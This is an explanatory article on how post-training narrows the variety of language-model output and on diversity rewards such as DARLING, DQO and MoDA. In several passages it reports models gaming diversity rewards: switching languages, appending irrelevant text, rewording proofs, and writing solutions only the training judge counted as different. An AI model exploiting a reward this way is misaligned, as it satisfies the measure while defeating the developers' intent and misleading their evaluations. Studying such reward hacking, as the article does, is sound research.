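The stories also became more alike. The similarity of each story's embedding to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points out of 100 when writers received one idea and by 0.72 when they received five. Both increases are small, about a tenth of the range among unaided writers, but they are unlikely to be due to chance. Readers could still sincerely call a story novel because they had seen only five others.

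PsyPost reports the same pattern in Wenger and Kenett's creativity tests, where individual chatbot answers were highly original and their similarity appeared only when the researchers compared answers from different models.

Thennal D K and Hatzel compared whole stories, using 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts. Each prompt had popular human stories of 200 to 300 words, and ten models answered the same prompts. To avoid copying, they chose human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other. Annotators read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. All three stories answered the same prompt, so a shared topic can't explain the result, whereas it could in some of the embedding studies.

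- When the first story came from a model, annotators chose another model's story over a person's 91% of the time.
- When the first story came from a person, they still chose a model's story over another person's 73% of the time.

The second result makes sense if models write something like an average story, which is closer to most human stories than those stories are to each other.

Human annotators made only 28 comparisons of the first kind and 11 of the second. The researchers added more using an automatic method that agreed with the annotators 82% of the time. By this method, a model's story was closer to a human's story than to another model's in only 9% to 17% of comparisons.

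### Elias in the lighthouse

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) shows how repetitive AI-written stories can be. Hamilton and Mimno sent five versions of the prompt "Write a story" to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, running each version 1,000 times on each model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret."

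Some of the 11 words, such as "baker" and "mayor," are ordinary, so the 88.3% should be compared with a baseline. In a collection of 2,700 recent novels, the 11 words together make up about 82 of every million words. The models' stories averaged 640 words, and at most about 5% of passages of that length from the novels would contain any of the 11 words.

The researchers compared word frequencies in successive sources to find where the pattern came from. OLMo 3 is the only one of the four whose training data is public. The table shows occurrences per million words.

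| Source | "Elias" | "Elara" | "Lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent novels | 2.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in its post-training data | 52.7 | 108 | 10.1 |
| The 20,000 generated stories | 2,428 | 1,221 | 3,005 |

The names are more common in the post-training stories than in novels or web fiction, but far rarer than in the models' output. About 4% of the post-training stories (3,053 of 78,958) contain any of the 11 words. Hamilton and Mimno found that the share was 3.0% in the fine-tuning examples, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. They conclude that a small amount of preference data can have a disproportionate effect. They suggest that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content common in the other stories, and toward safe stories about lighthouses.

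This suggests a cause but doesn't demonstrate it. The shares are higher in the later stages, but about two-thirds of the stories with these words are in the fine-tuning examples. In the preference data, the researchers counted only the accepted answers. If the rejected ones mention Elias just as often, the data wouldn't train the model to favor him. Karouzos and colleagues' measurements of Olmo 3 also point to fine-tuning, because nearly all of the loss of variety in its reasoning models happened while they were learning to imitate examples.

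The habit may also have caused the stories in the data, since several of the datasets contain answers written by other models that may already have had it. The stories would then be a result of the habit as well as a way of passing it on. Nobody outside the companies that make Claude, Gemini and GPT can check the data for those models.

Researchers could settle much of this for OLMo by repeating its post-training without the 3,053 stories, and again without 3,053 random ones, then counting the lighthouses in each model's output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes Hamilton and Mimno's work as an end-to-end attribution to the source documents, but word counts cannot establish that.

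### Does it matter to someone who wants one story?

A parent who asks for one bedtime story loses nothing if a million other parents get a story about the same lighthouse. Readers in Doshi and Hauser's study enjoyed the AI-assisted stories more, and only someone comparing the whole collection could see that the stories were less varied.

The argument quickly weakens when the same person asks for more than one story. If 51.2% of stories contain a lighthouse, someone who sends the same bare request five times has an 83% chance of getting at least two stories with lighthouses. A magazine editor or a teacher reading 30 assignments would notice the repetition sooner. Most people ask for something more specific than "a story," although Hamilton and Mimno report similar behavior with more complex prompts.

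The other reason for calm is that prompts such as verbalized sampling may recover the variety. Mozo Quesada and colleagues built on that method to deal with repeated names. In their method:

1. The model writes a story with placeholders instead of names.
2. It proposes five sets of names, each with a probability.
3. Software checks how often each name has appeared in the model's earlier stories.
4. It favors sets that the model considers likely but hasn't overused, and fills in the placeholders.

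Across 20 models and four languages, this reduced the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. Banning the overused names worked much less well. The models overused other names instead, and the share of names found in civil registries fell by more than half.

Plots may be harder to vary than names. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed each model all the stories written so far, including those by other models, and asked for one as different as possible. The stories still resembled each other more than they resembled human ones. Raising the temperature had little effect except on a model that had been fine-tuned on examples but not yet trained on preferences. These tests used the least accurate of the study's three automatic graders, which matched human judgments 77% of the time and had been trained on stories by the same models. Nobody has yet used the same test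 to compare stories produced by verbalized sampling with human ones, which would show whether the method changes what happens in a story or mainly how it begins.

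## Training rewards that pay for diversity

Prompting methods such as verbalized sampling recover some of the variety a model lost in training. Developers can also change the reward so that the model loses less variety in the first place. Methods such as MARA do this by compensating for how common each output already is. Others include in the reward a measure of how much an answer differs from the rest.

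A diversity reward depends on how much an answer differs from others, so it has to be computed over a group of answers. GRPO already compares each answer's reward with its group's average, so developers only need to score how much each answer differs from the rest of the group and combine that score with the answer's quality.

### Multiplying and adding

Suppose a model writes six summaries of the Mill Bridge item. Four are versions of output A (about the closure), one is output B (about the free ferries), and one is an irrelevant sentence about penguins. Each summary's difference score is the share of the other five that make a different point.

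| Summary | Quality | Difference | Product | Sum | Sum with difference doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each version of A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Penguins | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Group average | | | 0.36 | 1.28 | 1.88 |

All three rewards favor B. Multiplying gives the penguin sentence a score far below average, so training makes such sentences rarer. When adding, the result depends on the weights. If difference counts double, the penguin sentence scores above average and training makes such sentences more common.

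Multiplying quality by diversity works only if the quality score has a meaningful zero, and a preference model's score doesn't have one. If every quality score in the table were 10 points higher, the reward would be 10.1 for the penguins and only 4.3 for each version of A.

### A learned test of sameness

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DARLING, which multiplies each answer's quality score by its diversity score. Like *NoveltyBench*, it uses a classifier to detect whether two answers mean the same thing. In the paper's example, two of four programming jokes play on the double meaning of "bug," so each of them differs from two of the other three jokes and gets a diversity score of 2/3. The remaining two jokes each differ from all the others and score 1.

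The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 chatbot prompts and used a preference model to score quality. They compared DARLING with GRPO, with a version of GRPO that favors unlikely answers, and with DivPO, which trains on pairs in which a good, unusual answer is preferred to a worse, common one. The win rates in the table are based on GPT-4o's judgments, and the last column shows the number of different answers on *NoveltyBench*.

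| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO favoring unlikely answers | 45.6% | 3.53 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Part of DARLING's lead in quality comes from a separate change to GRPO. Li and colleagues removed the step that divides rewards by their standard deviation, which magnifies noise when all the answers score about the same. GRPO without that step had a win rate of 52.6%, so this change accounts for more than half of DARLING's advantage over ordinary GRPO. It barely increased variety, raising the number of different answers to 2.28.

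The variety figures have a different weakness. DARLING's reward uses a classifier trained on the same human labels as the one *NoveltyBench* uses for testing, so the test closely resembles the reward.

Adding the two scores worked nearly as well as multiplying them once the researchers put both on the same scale. Adding gave a win rate of 53.2% and 5.23 different answers. The danger in the penguin example comes mainly from badly chosen weights.

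In one prompt, the user asked for a single store that sells leather wallets, with no reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, its four answers were more varied (Fossil, Coach and Bellroy twice) but followed the request less well, because each included several lines of reasons.

In competition mathematics, wrong solutions receive no reward, whatever their difference score. Compared with GRPO, DARLING raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B on four tests from 23.4% to 26.9% on one attempt, and from 53.4% to 61.0% over 128 attempts. Replacing the classifier with a count of four-word runs that appeared in no other solution lowered accuracy on one attempt to 22.5%. In that version, the model often raised its difference score by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

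### Volume instead of distance

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces DQO, a method that scores a whole group of answers at once. DQO turns each answer into an embedding vector of length 1 and makes a table of the similarities between the vectors. The determinant of that table is the squared volume of the shape the vectors span. For two answers with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*², which is 0 for identical answers, 0.36 for a similarity of 0.8, and 1 for a similarity of 0.

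The determinant is low when answers form two tight clusters, but the average distance between pairs, a simpler measure, can be high. Suppose four answers form two pairs, where the answers within each pair are identical and the two pairs' vectors point in opposite directions. Their average distance (1 − cosine similarity) is 1.33, compared with 1 for four unrelated answers with vectors at right angles. The determinant is 0 for the clusters and 1 for the unrelated answers. DQO adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the table to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, then adds a multiple of the determinant's logarithm to the quality scores.

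The researchers illustrated the difference by training models to recommend a city to visit and sampling each model 100 times.

| Reward | Cities recommended | Chance that two recommendations match |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 94% |
| Quality and average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, two others 15 | 38% |
| Quality and volume | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, eight others 14 | 29% |

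Volume gave 11 cities instead of 4, but most of the additional ones were rare.

In larger tests, DQO improved the best of several answers more reliably than the typical answer. On GSM8K school math problems, it solved 76.3% in one attempt and 91.2% within ten, while GRPO solved 76.8% and 87.9%. A simpler bonus for randomness in word choice did slightly better on both measures but lowered the quality of responses to general instructions.

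The model also learned to exploit the reward. When quality meant only a correct final answer, the model answered correctly and then added irrelevant text, which made its outputs look different. Multiplying the scores wouldn't have prevented this, because the correct answers still got full quality scores. Chen and colleagues switched to a preference model, which grades the whole text.

In *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) object to added bonuses because they give a model a second reward unrelated to correctness. Their method keeps the total reward for a group fixed and divides it among the correct answers based on how much each contributes to the group's volume. If two of three correct solutions are identical and the third is unrelated, the identical ones get about 0.92 each and the third gets 1.16, with the method's scaling constant set to 1. Qwen3-1.7B averaged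 35.3% on five math benchmarks after this training and 32.9% after DQO. The method still measures volume with embeddings, so rewording a correct solution can increase its share of the reward.

### Learning from unusual stories

*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate preference model. Each pair consists of human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts, and the story with more upvotes is treated as the preferred one.

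The method multiplies the loss for each pair of stories by a weight that depends on how far the winning story is from the other stories for the same prompt, in meaning, style or both. The most typical story gets a weight of 0, and the weights average 1. The model therefore learns more from popular stories that are unusual. Because the stories are fixed, the model can't increase a weight by writing something strange, which it could do if a reward scored its own outputs.

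Five of the authors compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written them. They judged the weighted model's set more varied than GPT-4o's every time, and said it had the best story 68% of the time, compared with 24% for GPT-4o. When they compared the weighted model with ordinary DPO, they judged the weighted model more varied 62% of the time and ordinary DPO more varied 26% of the time. This second comparison is weak evidence because the raters' agreement about variety was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect.

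One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." Two of GPT-4o's four stories were about a newly crowned king who doubts himself while his beloved reassures him, and the other two were close variations. The weighted model wrote about a president, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child who meets spirits while diving, and a young bear prince. The summaries of the storm and diving stories mention no king or leader, so some of the variety may come from ignoring the prompt.

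Quality fell when there were at most four stories per prompt, probably because too many winning stories had a weight of 0. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed this but somewhat reduced variety.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that stories became less varied in their emotional arcs and types of opening even under training methods meant to preserve diversity. A story can be far from the others in embedding space and still begin and develop like them.

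### One model, two modes

A model trained to vary its answers may also vary them when the user wants only the best one. *Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) addresses this with mode-conditioned training, or MoDA. During training, six copies of each prompt carry the instructions "You are role 1" to "You are role 6," and the model writes one answer for each. After training, users can add the roles to get a varied set of answers or leave them out to get one answer.

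The reward for each answer works as follows:

1. A preference model scores the answer and five answers from the starting model.
2. If the new answer beats a pass mark based on those five scores, it earns a difference score. Otherwise, it earns nothing for being different.
3. The difference score is based on the distance to the nearest of the other five new answers, so a duplicate earns nothing even if the rest of the group is far away.
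4. The quality and difference scores are added, with penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B without step-by-step reasoning. The first two columns measure variety on open-ended Infinity-Chat queries, and the last is average accuracy on seven standard tests with the roles left out.

| Training | Embedding distance | Effective number of answers | Accuracy |
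|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 0.132 | 1.83 | 62.9% |
| DARLING | 0.185 | 2.15 | 62.7% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 2.86 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 4.40 | 73.2% |

Two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, account for more than four-fifths of the accuracy gain over the starting model, which had done unusually badly on both. With reasoning turned on, the overall gain shrinks to one point.

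When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, up from 18 before training. When asked for a well-received book, the starting model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles produced five new titles, but four of them were similar (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*).

With reasoning turned on, the embedding distance reached 0.909. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas were about 0.3 apart, and answers to unrelated prompts were about 0.9 apart. The studies used different embedding models, but a distance of 0.909 suggests that some answers may have had little to do with the question. On *NoveltyBench*, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39 as distance rose from 0.258 to 0.800.

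Other tests added the scores without a pass mark. A small weight on difference had little effect, and large weights made the answers varied but much less accurate when the roles were in use.

*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) fine-tunes a model to choose and mark the passages in which it should write more freely, like a base model. Raters found this model's stories more creative than the ordinary post-trained model's in 70.3% of cases.

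### Phrasing or method?

All these results depend on a measure of difference. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked such measures on mathematical solutions, where real differences are easier to define. The paper counts two correct solutions as different if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently, or view it differently, such as with coordinates instead of pure geometry.

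Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees labeled 80 pairs of solutions by this rule. Each pair received two labels, which matched for 80% of the pairs. Common measures often ranked the pairs incorrectly. In one example, two solutions used the same formula but arranged the algebra differently, while a third used another method but similar notation. Word overlap and embedding distance both rated the two solutions that shared a method as more different than a pair that used different methods.

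Some of the errors came from material that correct solutions to the same problem share. They restate the same conditions and end with the same answer, and typically about 61% of their words overlapped. Other errors came from rewording, as even light changes in notation moved solutions with the same method further apart than solutions with different methods.

To study more solutions, the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions into groups by method. It matched human labels on 85% of pairs. They repeated the work with Claude Sonnet 5 and reached the same conclusions. Existing measures could usually distinguish sets with one method from sets with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two methods from three.

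The researchers then trained two small Qwen2.5 models with DQO and with DIVER, which rewards varied wording or varied equations. The table shows the average number of different methods used in 16 correct solutions. Since only correct solutions were counted, fewer errors don't explain the declines.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.51 |
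| DIVER, varied wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, varied equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

After training, the 7B model used fewer solution methods with each of the three diversity rewards than with GRPO, which had no diversity reward. DIVER preserved the variety of wording it rewarded, but 80.6% of its later gain came from solutions that used the same method.

### Training on a judge's idea of variety

If a judge can recognize different methods, its verdicts can be used as the reward. Lee and colleagues tried this on the 3B model. A smaller judge, Qwen3.5-35B, sorted each set of correct solutions into groups by method, and each solution in a group of *n* received a bonus of 1/√*n*. A solution whose method was used only once received 1, while four solutions that shared a method received 0.5 each. Two other versions used different formulas. GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, then counted the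 methods separately.

| Training | Methods counted by the training judge | Methods counted by the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Bonus of 1/√*n* | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Smoothed version of 1/√*n* | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Bonus of 1/*n* | 1.71 | 1.49 |

The training judge found no more variety after training than in the starting model. Under the first bonus, its count of different methods fell by 18%, and the second judge's fell by 38%. Compared with GRPO, two of the three bonuses raised the training judge's count slightly, but all three lowered the second judge's. The second judge had counted more methods than the training judge before training and after GRPO, but it counted fewer after every bonus. The models had apparently learned to write solutions that only the training judge counted as different. The experiment used one small model, so the effect may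 be weaker or stronger at larger sizes.

A model can exploit a diversity grader in the same way as a quality grader, because both make the same kinds of error. A diversity grader can falsely accept two versions of one answer as different, or falsely reject two real alternatives as the same. Training reinforces the false acceptances because they are usually the easiest way to raise the reward. For example, rewriting a proof in other symbols is easier than finding a second proof. A quality check doesn't prevent this, since the rewritten proof is still correct.

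A classifier that was accurate before training can become inaccurate as training shifts the model toward pairs of outputs that the classifier misjudges. Developers can check for this by having people label pairs of the trained model's outputs, or by using a second grader that never contributes to the reward.

### Models can also be too varied

Most of these methods treat more variety as better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) instead compares a model's variety with that of a target population. It divides the chance that two independent answers from the model match by the same chance for the population. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much.

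If 60% of people write A and 40% write B, two of them match with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. A model that always writes A has a ratio of 1/0.52, or 1.92. A model that writes each half the time has a ratio of 0.96, so it is slightly too varied. The ratio doesn't show whether the model favors the answer most people write, since a model that writes B 60% of the time and A 40% also has a ratio of 1.

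The researchers tested two Gemma and two Qwen models. On three opinion surveys, the models answered as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the four models gave too narrow a range of answers, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9, and the fourth had a ratio close to 1. On programming problems, the researchers compared the models' programs with accepted human programs, using similarity instead of exact matches. Both Gemma models' programs varied too little, and both Qwen models' programs varied too much. The programs only had to parse as Python, not be correct, so some of the extra variety may have been mistakes.

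Fine-tuning on answers from the target population moved the models' ratios toward 1, whether they started above or below it. In the surveys, every median was within 10% of 1 after about 3,000 examples. Small datasets could move the ratio further from 1, and one model's rose from near 1 to 2.2 before recovering. The gap between the two matching probabilities provably can't exceed the square root of KL(*P*|*Q*), where *P* is the population's distribution and *Q* the model's, so a model that learns the population's distribution well enough must also learn its variety.

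This fits with the narrowing of Olmo 3's Think model, which imitated other models instead of a varied group of people.

### How much variety is right?

A diversity reward implicitly sets a target for how often a model gives each good answer, even if nobody chose that target. Suppose A and B are equally good, and a model writes A a fraction *q* of the time. DARLING multiplies quality by a difference score, which is about 1 − *q* for A and *q* for B. Ignoring any KL penalty, the two rewards are equal only when *q* is 0.5, so training pushes the model toward writing A and B equally often, even if 90% of people would write A.

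Equal shares suit a search for alternatives, such as different repairs to a program, but variety helps there only if the model can carry out the alternatives. Lee and colleagues found that, for the same number of attempts, sets of solutions covering more methods gave better results. But fine-tuning a model to look for several methods helped mainly on problems it could solve by each method.

A simulated opinion survey should match the distribution of views in the population rather than give each view an equal share, so a view held by 2% of people should appear 2% of the time. A factual question should get one answer.

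Stories and advice are harder cases. Rewarding a model for using ideas as often as human writers do would keep those writers' favorite ideas common, while rewarding it for using every idea equally often would give an eccentric idea as much space as a popular one. A developer could test what users prefer by showing them sets of answers with different amounts of variety and recording how many answers they considered worth having.
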